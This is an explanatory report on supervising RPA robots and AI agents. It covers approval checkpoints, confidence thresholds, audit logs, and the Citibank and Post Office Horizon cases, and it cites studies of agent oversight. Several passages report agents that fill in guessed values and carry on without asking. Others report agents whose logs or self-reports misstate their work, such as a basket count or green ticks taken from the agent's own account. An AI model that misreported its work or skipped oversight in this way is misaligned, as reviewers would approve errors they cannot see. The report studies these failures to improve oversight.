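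The robot doesn't have to wait for the person's answer. Once the person has answered, UiPath lets any available robot finish the job and keeps one log covering the robots and the reviewer. The second robot may be on another computer, so the script probably has to sign in to the accounting system and find the claim again. It also has to fetch any password again, because UiPath clears variables of the type used for secrets when a script resumes.

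As with a browser agent's approval request, the manager only makes a decision, so the robot has little to catch up on. But if the employee corrected the claim from 180 to 1,800 euros while the manager was deciding, the robot would approve a figure the manager never saw. A well-written script checks that the amount on the form still matches the one the manager saw before it continues.

An attended robot can prompt the employee as soon as it needs input. Robocorp's *Attended and unattended automation* gives three examples: confirmation before a particular operation, a choice from a list, and a file. The employee started the job and is already at the computer, so the request needs no queue and the employee is likely to understand it.

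### Confidence thresholds

A script can easily check whether a cost centre is missing, but it is harder to check whether software has read a scanned hotel bill correctly, because 180 euros and 130 euros are both valid amounts. Software that reads documents therefore commonly attaches a confidence score to each value. The company sets a threshold, and a person reviews any value that scores below it.

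Suppose the threshold is 0.90, and the software reads the date with a score of 0.98 and the amount with a score of 0.71. The software accepts the date, and a person checks the amount against the bill. If the company raised the threshold to 0.99, the person would check the date as well. A higher threshold catches more mistakes but creates more work, so a company might set a higher one for the amount and a lower one for the hotel's address.

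A score of 0.95 may not mean a 95 percent chance of being right. The company can find out by having someone check a random sample of the values that passed. If a fifth of those scored around 0.95 are wrong, the threshold is too low.

A threshold also doesn't help when the software correctly reads the wrong item. A hotel bill might list a 50-euro deposit above the 180-euro total. The software could read the deposit correctly, give it a high score and put it in the amount field.

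### Agents that carry on

A browser agent that finds the cost-centre box empty may copy the cost centre from last month's claim. That is often what the user wants, and it saves a reviewer some work. But if last month's trip was for a different project, the new claim will have the wrong cost centre, and the accounting system will accept it without raising an exception or putting anything in a queue.

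Scripts can also keep going when they should stop, as CoScripter did when it clicked random links. An agent's mistake is harder to spot because the agent chose the action for a reason, and the result usually looks sensible.

Developers sometimes design agents and workflows to keep going after an error. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform that connects applications and language models. Only 1,829 templates had any of the platform's error handling. Among their 5,383 error-handling points, the most common settings let a workflow continue or take another path after an error, retry a step, or produce output even when the normal output was missing. Only 111 points used the step that stops the workflow with an error.

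More error handling of this kind wouldn't solve the problem, because a language model can return a wrong cost centre without causing an error. Tang and colleagues could trace error handling to a model's output in only 684 templates. One template for processing invoices goes further by repairing badly formatted output, looking for duplicates, comparing each invoice with a database, and asking a person about ambiguous cases. But these checks don't compare the extracted amount with the original invoice, so a plausible wrong amount could still pass.

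### A script and an agent on the same website

*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a script with an agent. A doctor in Brazil had been collecting mammography and breast ultrasound reports by hand from a laboratory's website, and the researchers built a script and an agent to do the same job. Each had to find the patient, choose the right exams from 2024 and 2025, and download the reports. Each also had to leave out duplicates and letters for upcoming surgery, which had titles similar to those of the reports.

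Both processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. Four of the patients had no record at the laboratory. For the other 65, the researchers checked whether the software had been right to collect or leave each listed exam.

| Both rounds together | Script | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, out of 456 | 451 | 440 |
| Accuracy | 98.90% | 96.49% |
| Reports missed | 0 | 5 |
| Documents wrongly collected | 5 | 11 |
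| Average time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

At those speeds, one round of 69 patients takes the script about 18 minutes and the agent about four hours. A person could reasonably watch the script throughout, but few people would watch the agent for four hours, so it would need a good way to stop and ask a person.

The script's errors show that a fixed sequence of steps can go wrong without raising an exception. The laboratory's page contained several frames, which are sections that each load a separate document. The script sometimes picked the largest frame when the report was in another one, or read a frame before it had finished loading. It had three backup methods for getting a report, but each ran only if the previous method failed, and collecting the wrong document apparently counted as success. The researchers found the cause in the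 logs and corrected the rule, and the fault didn't recur in later tests.

The agent's errors were less regular. It missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and the same instructions. The published rates imply that it made 12 wrong decisions in the first round and 4 in the second, while the script made 3 in one round and 2 in the other. Schulz and colleagues couldn't explain the agent's variation. A developer can correct a rule that picks the wrong frame, but it's much less clear what to correct when the agent fails and then succeeds a week later, though nothing was changed.

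Schulz and colleagues also report that both systems collected every expected report for every registered patient. This can't be true of the agent's first round, in which it missed five. Their conclusion that the two systems were equally reliable at completing the job overstates the agent's reliability.

In other ways the test favoured the script. The website's layout didn't change during the study, so the test didn't show whether the agent could cope with a renamed button, which would have stopped the script. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-lite, a small model from 2025, and a current model might well make fewer mistakes. But the agent also had a lot of help. Ordinary code filtered the exams by date, recognised the letters and downloaded the reports, so the model mostly had to find its way around the website.

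They also told the agent to treat technical messages, such as one about losing focus between tabs, as problems to work around. This was sensible on an unreliable old website, where the agent might otherwise have kept restarting. But a developer who gives that instruction has to be sure the agent can tell a harmless message from one that should stop it.

The study is good evidence that a script can be cheaper and steadier on a website that doesn't change, but weak evidence about how accurate today's agents are.

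### Copilot Studio's human supervision

Microsoft offers a review feature, called human supervision, for Copilot Studio agents that operate a computer. These agents became generally available in May, according to Microsoft's *New and improved* (2026). When an agent needs a confirmation or a missing value, it may send a reviewer an email with a link to its current activity and a box for the answer. The reviewer types Yes to confirm an action. The reviewer can also answer in a panel beside the record of the agent's activity, and the agent resumes from the step where it paused.

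According to Microsoft, if nobody answers, the run stays paused until a deadline given in the email, then stops. OpenAI's withdrawn ChatGPT agent could sometimes continue without an answer. Stopping is usually safer, because leaving a claim as a draft does less harm than sending it with a guessed amount.

The weakness comes earlier, when the model determines whether a person is needed. A script that tests for an empty cost centre stops every time the box is empty, but a model stops only if it detects the problem. Microsoft warns that takeover requests may fail to appear when a person would want one and may appear when nobody needs one, so companies shouldn't rely on the feature as a fail-safe.

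The feature doesn't enforce a company's own rules either. A maker could instruct the agent to ask before filing any claim above 200 euros, but Microsoft doesn't guarantee that it will. Microsoft also recommends controls such as accounts with few permissions and lists of allowed websites, which still apply when the agent fails to ask.

The question may also go to the wrong person. By default, only the maker of the tool receives review requests. If someone in IT built the expenses agent and shared it with the finance team, that person would receive the question about a missing cost centre and might not know which project paid for the hotel. They could still type a plausible answer, and the agent would resume.

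Microsoft also warns that the agent may ask for information it shouldn't have. Reviewers should never reply with a password or card number, partly because the company's database and audit logs may keep the answer where authorised colleagues can read it.

Microsoft reports that the feature generally works as expected in its own evaluations, but gives no rate for missed or unnecessary requests. Its mid-2026 documentation puts the whole tool's success rate at about 80 percent on web tasks and 35 percent in desktop applications, though these rates may have improved since. They also don't show how many failures went unnoticed. Entering the wrong amount, for example, may be less visible than getting stuck in a loop. Microsoft states in the same documentation that the tool isn't intended for making financial transactions.

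Microsoft's *Enabling makers to require human approval for tool calls* (2026), a roadmap entry for a feature planned for release in September, describes a firmer checkpoint. The maker turns on approval for a particular tool, such as the one that sends emails. Every attempt to use that tool then pauses, whatever the agent's instructions, and a person can approve it once, approve it for the session or deny it. Approving for the session presumably lets later uses go ahead without asking, including those the person would have refused.

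This setting suits tools that do one thing. An agent that files claims by moving a mouse uses the same tool to open the form, choose "Hotel" and press Submit. A person asked to approve that tool would probably either be interrupted for harmless steps or approve the entire job in advance, because the setting can't apply to pressing Submit alone.

### When other agents ask

Current agents also mix fixed rules with the model's judgment.

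| Product and setting | When it pauses | What triggers the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome, manual approval | Before every action | A fixed rule |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic approval | When an action seems to need the user | Claude's check of its own actions |
| Gemini in Chrome | Before purchases, messages, and banking or medical sites | A list for the sites, largely the model for the rest |
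| ChatGPT's cloud browser | Before using a website and before consequential actions | A default rule for websites, probably the model for actions |
| Copilot Studio, human supervision | When it needs a confirmation or a missing value | The model |
| Copilot Studio, tool approval | Before each use of a chosen tool, unless approved for the session | A fixed rule |

In Anthropic's manual mode, the user chooses Allow or Deny before each action. This is the most dependable rule in the table, but a hotel claim might take a dozen actions, so the user would answer eleven questions about opening the form and filling in fields before being asked about submitting it. In automatic mode, the user might get only that last question, provided Claude recognises that submitting the form matters. Anthropic advises users to confirm sensitive tasks in any case.

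Companies rarely publish how often their agents ask for confirmation when they should. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is an exception, though it covers a product OpenAI has since withdrawn. OpenAI trained the agent to ask before taking actions with outside effects, such as buying something or sending an email. In tests, it asked before 91.0 percent of the actions that called for confirmation. Two versions of its predecessor, Operator, scored 90.8 and 92.1 percent. OpenAI believes the agent's true rate is higher than 91.0 percent, because many of the apparent failures were mistakes in the test.

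The agent did better on the most serious actions. It asked before every financial transaction and every change to permissions, and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases alongside these rates, so it's hard to know how much weight to give the perfect scores.

The rates also measure only whether the agent asked. An agent that interrupted the user before every click would score 100 percent, and so would one that asked "Shall I submit the claim for 180 pounds?" when the bill was in euros. A company choosing an agent would want to know how often it asks needlessly, and whether its questions give the user enough information to spot a mistake.

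On sensitive sites, ChatGPT agent checked that the user was watching, as Atlas did. This "watch mode" paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. The rule is useful because it doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty. But it can detect only that somebody is there, so a user who occasionally moves the mouse while talking to a colleague might satisfy it. OpenAI warned users that confirmations and watch mode don't remove all the risk.

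Outside these products, many designs have no step that requires a person's decision. Tang and colleagues found a human approval step between a language model and an outside action in 167 of the 6,003 n8n templates (2.78 percent). In another 1,592 templates (26.52 percent), the model's output could lead to an outside action, such as an email or a database update, without a person or a detected check in between. Another 2,509 had automatic steps, such as a condition or a format check, before the action.

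Templates that never reach an outside action have less need for approval. Among the 4,268 that do reach one, about 4 percent had a human step. The researchers' software looked for fairly explicit signs of approval and may have missed some approval steps. It also counted a template as having human control if any route passed through a person, even if others didn't. Public templates are often demonstrations, and a company might add approvals before using one, so the figures don't show how many live systems run without approval.

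One template that Tang and colleagues examined handles approval well. A language model improves a piece of writing, and the workflow sends it to a reviewer through Slack or email. The workflow publishes the piece if the reviewer approves it and sends it to a separate step if the reviewer rejects it. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the workflow passes the decision to a manager. Passing an expense claim to a manager would also be better than letting the job expire, because the employee might not learn that nobody had decided.

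### How many errors get through

A checkpoint can fail because the system never sends an error to a reviewer, or because the reviewer overlooks it. A simple formula combines the two:

$$\text{errors that get through} = N \times e \times (1 - s \times c)$$

Here *N* is the number of cases, *e* is the share of cases that contain an error, *s* is the share of those errors that the system sends for review, and *c* is the share of the reviewed errors that people catch.

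If 3 percent of 1,000 expense claims contain an error, a little below the agent's rate in the hospital-report study, there are 30 errors. If the system sends 80 percent of those for review, reviewers see 24. If they catch 70 percent of the errors they see, they stop about 17, and about 13 get through. Reviewers never saw 6 of those 13, and saw but missed the other 7.

The company might respond by having people review every claim. This raises *s* to 1, so reviewers see all 30 errors. But if the extra work lowers their catch rate to 50 percent, 15 errors get through, two more than before.

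The catch rate might fall because reviewers would have more claims to read and a smaller share would contain errors. Suppose the first system sent 200 claims for review, including the 24 with errors, so about one in eight was wrong. If reviewers had to check all 1,000, they would read five times as many claims, and only about one in 33 would be wrong. With these figures, reviewing everything is better only if reviewers catch more than 56 percent of the errors. If they still caught 70 percent, only 9 errors would get through. Estimating how far the catch rate would fall requires evidence on how attention holds up over repeated use.

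The formula leaves out the cost of the reviewers' time and the correct claims they reject. It also counts all errors equally, although a company would gladly let ten wrong hotel categories through to stop one wrong payment of 20,000 euros, so it makes sense to calculate separate figures for expensive mistakes.

OpenAI's 91.0 percent shouldn't be used as *s*, because it measures how often the agent asked before certain actions, whether or not anything was wrong. To estimate *s* and *c*, a company could check a random sample of unreviewed claims and put some claims with known errors into the reviewers' queue. Both take effort, but the company needs them to know how well its checkpoint works.

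Adding reviewers can raise *c*, but the gain depends heavily on whether they miss errors independently. If three people each miss 30 percent of the errors independently, only 2.7 percent get past all three, because 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 is 0.027. In the first example, the number of errors that get through would fall from 13 to about 7, including the 6 that never went to review.

### Three approvers at Citibank

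In August 2020, Citibank sent hundreds of millions of dollars by mistake even though three people had approved the payment. The federal appeals court opinion in *Citibank v. Brigade* (2d Cir. 2022) recounts the error. No software agent was involved, but the case is useful because every person in the chain reviewed the transaction.

Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them to the lenders. On 11 August it was supposed to send the lenders some interest. The remaining principal, about $894 million, wasn't due for another three years. But the easiest, and perhaps only, way to process the transaction in Citibank's software, Flexcube, was to enter it as if Revlon were paying off the whole loan. The staff then had to direct the principal to a "wash account", which would keep the money inside the bank.

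Flexcube sent such payments out by default. To stop the principal from going out, the staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". They filled in only "principal". The label must have made this look right, since they wanted to keep the principal.

Citibank called its procedure "six-eye" approval. One employee entered the payment, a second checked it, and a senior manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that the "principal" field was enough, so the second and third approvers could see the wash account where they expected it and take that as confirmation. In the formula, *s* was 1 because the transaction went to review, but *c* was zero for this error and would have stayed zero with a fourth approver who held the same belief.

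Flexcube displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the trial judge found that the warning didn't give the amount. The staff expected the interest to leave, so the warning was consistent with what they thought they were doing.

Citibank discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders refused, keeping about $500 million in total. Revlon was in serious financial trouble, and shares in the loan were trading at 20 to 30 percent of their face value, so the lenders had good reason to want to keep a full repayment. The trial court let them keep the money, but the Second Circuit overturned that judgment in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

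A single case can't show how often approvers share a mistake, and this one is famous because it was so expensive. But it happened in an ordinary way. People who learn a system from the same colleagues, or read the same summary of a transaction, are likely to misunderstand it in the same way. If an agent reports "I have entered the total from the bill" and three managers approve the claim based on that sentence, the company has hardly checked the amount.

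Citibank's third approver would have been more useful checking a list of outgoing payments and their total instead of the Flexcube entry screen. The list would have shown nearly $900 million about to leave the bank, when the manager expected to send only interest. For the hotel claim, one person could approve the expense in the usual form while another compared the outgoing payment with the original bill.

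## What the audit trail records and who reads it

Some errors get past every checkpoint, and a company may not discover them until weeks later. The company then depends on the audit trail to find out how they happened. The audit trail records who or what took each action, when, and under which login.

### What a robot's log contains

Suppose an auditor finds that the unattended robot that approves hotel claims under 200 euros has approved one for 2,000. An RPA platform's log might contain these entries:

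| Log entry | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Job start and end | 02:00 to 02:14 on 3 March | Was the robot running when the approval went through? |
| Script version | Version 13 | Which rule did it follow? |
| Robot login | expenses-approver-1 | Whose permissions did it use? |
| Transaction | Claim 4471, 2,000 euros, approved | What did it do with this claim? |
| Exception | Claim 4472, no cost centre | Which claims did it set aside, and why? |
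| Credential change | An administrator replaced the password on 1 March | Who has handled the robot's login? |
| Screenshot or video (some platforms) | The claim just before approval | What was on the screen? |

The script version is probably the most useful entry in this case. If version 12 had a limit of 200 euros and version 13 has a limit of 20,000, the auditor has found the cause and can ask who made the change. The auditor can also run version 13 on the same claim and expect the same result.

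Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024), in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation*, recommend that companies log each robot's start and stop times, its successes and failures, and the details of any error. They wrote the guidance for COSO, a committee of five professional bodies for accountants, auditors and financial executives, whose framework many companies use to design their financial controls. They say an auditor should be able to retrace and reproduce everything an unattended robot did.

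That standard is much harder to meet with a browser agent, because the agent has no approval rule that an auditor can look up and a second run may turn out differently, as it did in the Brazilian hospital-report study. The auditor therefore needs a record of what was on the agent's screen at the time.

Even a complete log can be misleading, because "successful" usually means only that the script reached its last step. The script may still have collected the wrong document, as sometimes happened in the hospital study.

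### COSO's controls for robots

Four of the controls in the COSO guidance help an auditor make sense of a log like this one.

The first is an inventory of all unattended robots, listing each one's purpose, location, version and the person responsible for it. Somebody should regularly compare it with the robots that are running. Without the inventory, the auditor might not know that "expenses-approver-1" is a robot, or whom to ask about it.

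Change management covers the step from version 12 of a script to version 13. Anyone who wants to change a script submits a written request giving the reason, the expected effect and the risks. A designated team evaluates the request, and somebody tests the new version and documents the result. The auditor can then compare the request with what the script does. If the request mentions only a new date format but the script also has a new limit, the auditor can ask the person who submitted the request about the limit.

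Under restricted release, the people who write and test a change can't also put it into live use, so a colleague has to release version 13. This check works only if the colleague reads the change. Someone who trusts the description "minor fix" will release the new limit with the rest of the version.

The last control is to log deviations from the robot's schedule. Monitoring software compares each run with the timetable and alerts someone if, say, the robot starts on a Sunday afternoon or takes much longer than usual. This could expose someone using the robot at odd hours, but not version 13, which starts at two every morning and finishes on time.

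The inventory control covers only unattended robots, although a checklist at the end of the guidance covers all robots. Attended robots work under the employee's login, so the expenses website records that the employee typed the amount and pressed Submit. The RPA platform's log may be the only evidence that a robot did it. A browser agent running in the employee's own browser leaves the same entry on the website.

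COSO's controls are sensible, but the evidence for them comes from interviews with auditors and IT specialists and feedback from other professionals. Eulerich and colleagues don't measure whether companies that adopt the controls have fewer errors or less fraud.

### Changes to branch accounts in the Horizon case

The Post Office Horizon case involved remote support, not software robots, but it is relevant to robots and agents because one person could change an account and have the change recorded under another person's name.

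In 2000 the British Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system operated by Fujitsu, across its branches. Subpostmasters ran the branches under contract, and the Post Office held them responsible when the cash in the till fell short of Horizon's figure. The Post Office prosecuted some of them, and the Court of Appeal has since overturned convictions.

In a group claim against the Post Office, the High Court found that Fujitsu's support staff could remotely insert, edit and delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent (Fraser, 2019, *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*). Several groups of staff had this power. The technical experts on both sides agreed that anyone with the APPSUP role "could pretty much do whatever they wanted". Post Office staff could also insert transactions, but only while in the branch, where the subpostmaster or an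 assistant would probably notice them.

Before the trial, the two sides disagreed about whether a subpostmaster could recognise a transaction that Fujitsu had inserted. One argument was that a counter number above 32 would distinguish it from the branch's own entries. By the time Fujitsu's witnesses gave evidence, they had accepted a different account, given by a witness named Roll. Godeseth, one of Fujitsu's witnesses, confirmed that an inserted transaction would look as though the subpostmaster had made it.

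For example, if a support worker inserts a cash sale of 500 pounds, Horizon's figure for the cash in the till rises by 500 pounds. No cash was added to the till, so the branch has a shortfall. If the entry appears under the subpostmaster's name, the obvious explanation is that the subpostmaster made the sale and lost or took the cash.

The Post Office had described the arrangement differently in a draft published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). It wrote that an inserted transaction had its own type of identifier and did not appear under the user ID of anyone in the branch. According to the draft, the Post Office and Fujitsu both had to approve a formal request, and two people at Fujitsu had to approve the change itself. Someone had added a note in brackets after the sentence about the formal request, asking whether it was correct.

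The draft may accurately describe one official procedure. Fujitsu had a special tool for inserting transactions, and the subpostmaster consented to its one documented use. But Fraser considered the argument about this tool a "sideshow", because staff with the more powerful roles could do far more without it. A company that checks only how the approved tool labels a change will miss the changes people make by other routes.

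The judgment found clear instances of remote access affecting the reliability of branch accounts. It did not decide whether a remote change had caused any particular subpostmaster's shortfall, and software bugs could also cause shortfalls.

### The controls on remote access

Fujitsu did restrict remote access to branch counter computers. According to another document from the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, an employee needed security and financial vetting, a two-factor token, a password, a private key and access to an internal network. Staff typically ran prepared scripts on the counter, which reduced the risk of typing errors. These were good precautions against outsiders, but they did not record what an authorised employee did after logging in.

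The court found that the permission controls were inadequate. Everyone in Fujitsu's support centre had the APPSUP role for many years, although according to internal documents they shouldn't have. There were no logs of privileged users before 2009. From then until July 2015, the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off, so they could show that a support worker had been in the system for an hour but not what the person had changed. The experts agreed that even the later logs contained too little to be useful evidence about remote access.

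Fujitsu also had forms for proposing changes to live data. Staff filled in a fair number of these after the change was made, and in many cases whoever raised the form was also supposed to monitor the change. COSO's rule on restricted release is meant to prevent much the same thing.

The experts could only roughly estimate how often staff used these powers. The surviving logs contained 2,175 uses of the APPSUP role between 2009 and 2019, or about one each working day. The Fujitsu witnesses, who hadn't reviewed the logs closely, described this as support work but gave very little detail. Fraser blamed Fujitsu's poor records for the lack of a precise answer to what was "a very simple question".

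Patterson (2024), in *Fourth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, told the public inquiry that a written policy required two members of staff to be present whenever support staff changed code or data. Staff also had to record what they changed and who changed it. A version of this policy dates from December 1998. Yet former support staff told the inquiry that people could ignore the procedures without being detected, and that at certain times the system didn't log everything support staff did. External auditors raised concerns about privileged access in 2011, 2012 and 2017.

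Patterson, a Fujitsu director, compiled the statement largely from documents, so it is better evidence of what the policies required than of what people did. The admissions are more credible because they go against the company's interest.

Fujitsu has since tightened the system. In October 2016 it stopped giving staff the APPSUP role by default and began granting it temporarily, with approval in advance. In 2022 it started sending the Post Office weekly reports of remote access to branch counters, and that November it extended its logging of every action a person takes in a database to the main branch database. Granting a powerful role temporarily makes it easier to connect each use with a reason, and an agent's permissions could work the same way.

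### Who could read the Horizon records

The subpostmasters, who had the most to lose from a wrong entry, had the least access to the records. They could see individual transactions for only 42 days, which the Post Office later extended to 60. They could print the log on a till roll, but a single busy day produced an extremely long strip of paper. Only the fuller audit data showed which buttons someone had pressed in the branch, and Fujitsu controlled the archive that held it.

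The Post Office couldn't open that archive either. It had to ask Fujitsu, which had a scale of charges for such requests, and it relied on Fujitsu to determine whether a bug had caused a shortfall. *Post Office Board Subcommittee Group Litigation Update* (Foat and Williams, 2019), a paper for the Post Office's board, noted that the Post Office had accepted before the trial that Fujitsu could change branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. It did so only after Fujitsu had given incorrect evidence on the point. The Post Office was using the records to accuse people, but it had to ask Fujitsu, whose staff could alter the accounts, how reliable those records were.

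Horizon also had no button for disputing a figure, and Godeseth told the court that this was deliberate. Subpostmasters could phone a helpline, but Horizon didn't record the dispute. At the end of each trading period, they had to complete a statement using Horizon's figures or the branch couldn't trade in the next one. They had to make up any shortfall below 150 pounds immediately, but could ask for time to pay a larger one.

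The accounts therefore showed that subpostmasters had accepted figures they may have known were wrong. Fraser held that nobody could criticise them for accepting an entry when they had no choice. A user's approval of a browser agent's work could have the same weakness. If the only options are Approve and Cancel, and Cancel throws away an hour's work, a log entry of "approved by user" is poor evidence that the user agreed with every figure in the form.

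Patterson (2024), in *Fifth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, explained that Fujitsu still held the archive but no longer wanted its data used against postmasters. Fujitsu had asked the Post Office to state on each request whether the data was for compensation or for an investigation, but the Post Office hadn't accepted the change. Fujitsu kept supplying the data because postmasters needed it to claim compensation, and expected to hand the whole archive to the Post Office in early 2025.

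That transfer would end the need to go through Fujitsu, but it wouldn't by itself give subpostmasters better access. An employee whose company accuses them of filing a false claim is in a similar position if only administrators can see the agent's log.

### Session replay in Copilot Studio

Microsoft's Copilot Studio keeps a much more detailed record than Horizon did. When an agent operates a computer, the session replay shows screenshots that a reviewer can step through. According to Microsoft's preview documentation, the log also gives the type, screen coordinates and time of each action. A summary lists the instructions, the websites and applications visited, the credentials used, the login on the machine, and the number of times the agent asked for human help.

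With the screenshots and coordinates, a reviewer can see that the agent clicked on "Meals" when it should have clicked on "Hotel". The mistake wouldn't be visible in a log with only "selected a category". The transcript also includes the agent's reasoning messages, which might explain why it chose that category. But a model's explanation doesn't always match the process that produced its action, so a reviewer should treat these messages as leads.

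The detailed log lasts for seven days by default. That is shorter than the 42 days that subpostmasters had, and an employee might not notice a wrong claim until the money arrives at the end of the month. A company can choose a longer period or keep the logs forever, which takes more storage. It can also leave screenshots out of the detailed log, but the agent's ordinary transcript still includes them, so a company that changed this setting to keep payslips out of its records might still have them there.

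It is less clear whether the log separates the agent's actions from those of the people around it. Suppose an employee called J. Smith asks an agent to file a hotel claim, takes over to correct the date, and then lets the agent finish. A useful record would look something like this:

```
time      login     acted by   action
10:02:11  j.smith   agent      typed 180.00 in Amount
10:02:40  j.smith   j.smith    changed Date to 2 March
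10:03:05  j.smith   agent      clicked Submit
                               (approved by j.smith at 10:03:01)
```

Without the third column, all three actions appear to be J. Smith's. Microsoft's list of fields includes "user context used" for each action, which presumably identifies the login, but it has no field for a person who took over. The number of calls for human help shows that the agent asked for help, but not who answered or what that person did. Other parts of the transcript may contain some of this information, and Microsoft may have added fields since the preview.

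The gap matters most when several people share an agent that uses the credentials of the person who built it. If a finance manager built an expenses agent, every claim it files could appear under the manager's login, no matter who asked for it. An auditor would then have to match the log against the agent's conversations to find out who requested each claim.

A product could stop taking screenshots during a takeover, as ChatGPT agent did, and still log who was in control and when the takeover began and ended. An auditor would then know that J. Smith, and not the agent, could have changed the date.

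No change to Copilot Studio would affect the expenses website's own log, which would still show only J. Smith unless the company gave the agent a separate account. When the agent's log disagrees with the website's, the website's is better evidence of what the company received, because the agent didn't write it.

### Whether people find errors in the record

A detailed log is useful only if people can find mistakes in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that tested this. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft Research, and the agent they used was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that lists its steps, adds summaries and stores screenshots.

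In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once: putting a pizza in an online basket, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Excluding runs that hit time limits or technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9 attempts, the recipe task in 5 of 10, and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

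Most of the aquarium errors were small steps that changed the answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

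The pizza error is a clear case of a false record. One participant had added two side dishes to the order. The log recorded three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to the evidence, and a "specification" listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed. Participants judged whether each answer was correct. When it was wrong, they caught the error in 9 of 23 judgements (39 percent) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52 percent) with the linked text and 15 of 23 (65 percent) with the specification.

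Each design came with different tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study. The reasons people gave are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price on the fourth page.

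For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and recruited 12 new people. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the participant to the relevant step and screenshot. Each participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one, and half of each set was wrong.

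The researchers report the differences as Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two averages in units of the ordinary spread of the results. For two separate groups of results, the formula is

$$g = J \times \frac{M_{new} - M_{old}}{s}, \qquad J = 1 - \frac{3}{4(n-2) - 1}$$

where the two *M*s are the averages, *s* is the pooled standard deviation, *n* is the total number of results, and *J* is a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

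When participants correctly found an error, they took 270.8 seconds on average with the old display and 229.6 with the new one. Dividing the difference of −41.2 seconds by the standard deviation of about 61.7 gives −0.67, or −0.65 after the correction. The minus sign means that participants were faster with the new display.

| Measure | Old display | New display | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
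| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Time for all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The gain in speed is uncertain because its interval includes zero. Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 to 37, but the published averages imply that people caught no more wrong answers with the new display, finding 13 of 24 with each. The two extra correct judgements came from accepting two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old display.

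People who missed an error were noticeably more confident with the new display. This is the most worrying result, although it rests on only 11 missed errors with each display, and the interval barely excludes zero. It is plausible because the researchers prepared the ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the extra confidence. On an expense claim, a tick next to "amount matches the bill" would be very weak evidence if its only source was the agent that had misread the bill.

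The test may have understated how much a better display can help. Participants could use the web freely, and many repeated the task themselves, which would tend to reduce the difference between the two displays. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. The answers came from GPT-5. A newer model would probably make fewer errors, but they wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot.

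Participants in the second and third studies particularly liked the list of assumptions. An employee who reads "cost centre copied from last month's claim" can tell whether the two trips were for the same project without studying forty clicks. But the researchers wrote those lists themselves. A working product would need software that recognises when the agent has assumed something, and an agent that copied the cost centre without treating it as a guess might leave it off the list.

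## What happens to supervisors over time

An employee who has filed hotel claims by hand for years can usually tell when a form or log looks wrong. That knowledge comes from doing the work, and a robot takes over most of it. A few years later, the employee may have forgotten what a correct claim looks like, or the company may have lost track of who is supposed to be watching the robot.

### Robots without supervisors

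*The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)* (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024) identifies five problems, based on interviews with professionals at various companies about the drawbacks of RPA. Companies often use robots as a quick fix for a bad system, and they underestimate what robots cost to maintain and secure. They struggle to divide control between a central team and individual departments. Robots can run without adequate oversight, and employees can forget how to do the work themselves.

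The oversight problem starts with how easy robots are to set up. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists unauthorised activity and data breaches among the possible results. In Hurst's (2023) *Q&A*, Waddoups explained that the employees closest to a task can build a robot for it without knowing how to code. This is convenient, but it makes it very hard for central IT specialists to manage all the robots. One company in the study got into trouble with its external auditors because it did not know how many robots it had.

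The auditors could have found their answer in an inventory like the one COSO recommends. Without one, an accountant could build a robot that copies totals from the expenses site, then move to another department without anyone else knowing the robot exists. If somebody later rearranged the site's columns, the robot might copy the wrong figure every night, and nobody would know to check it.

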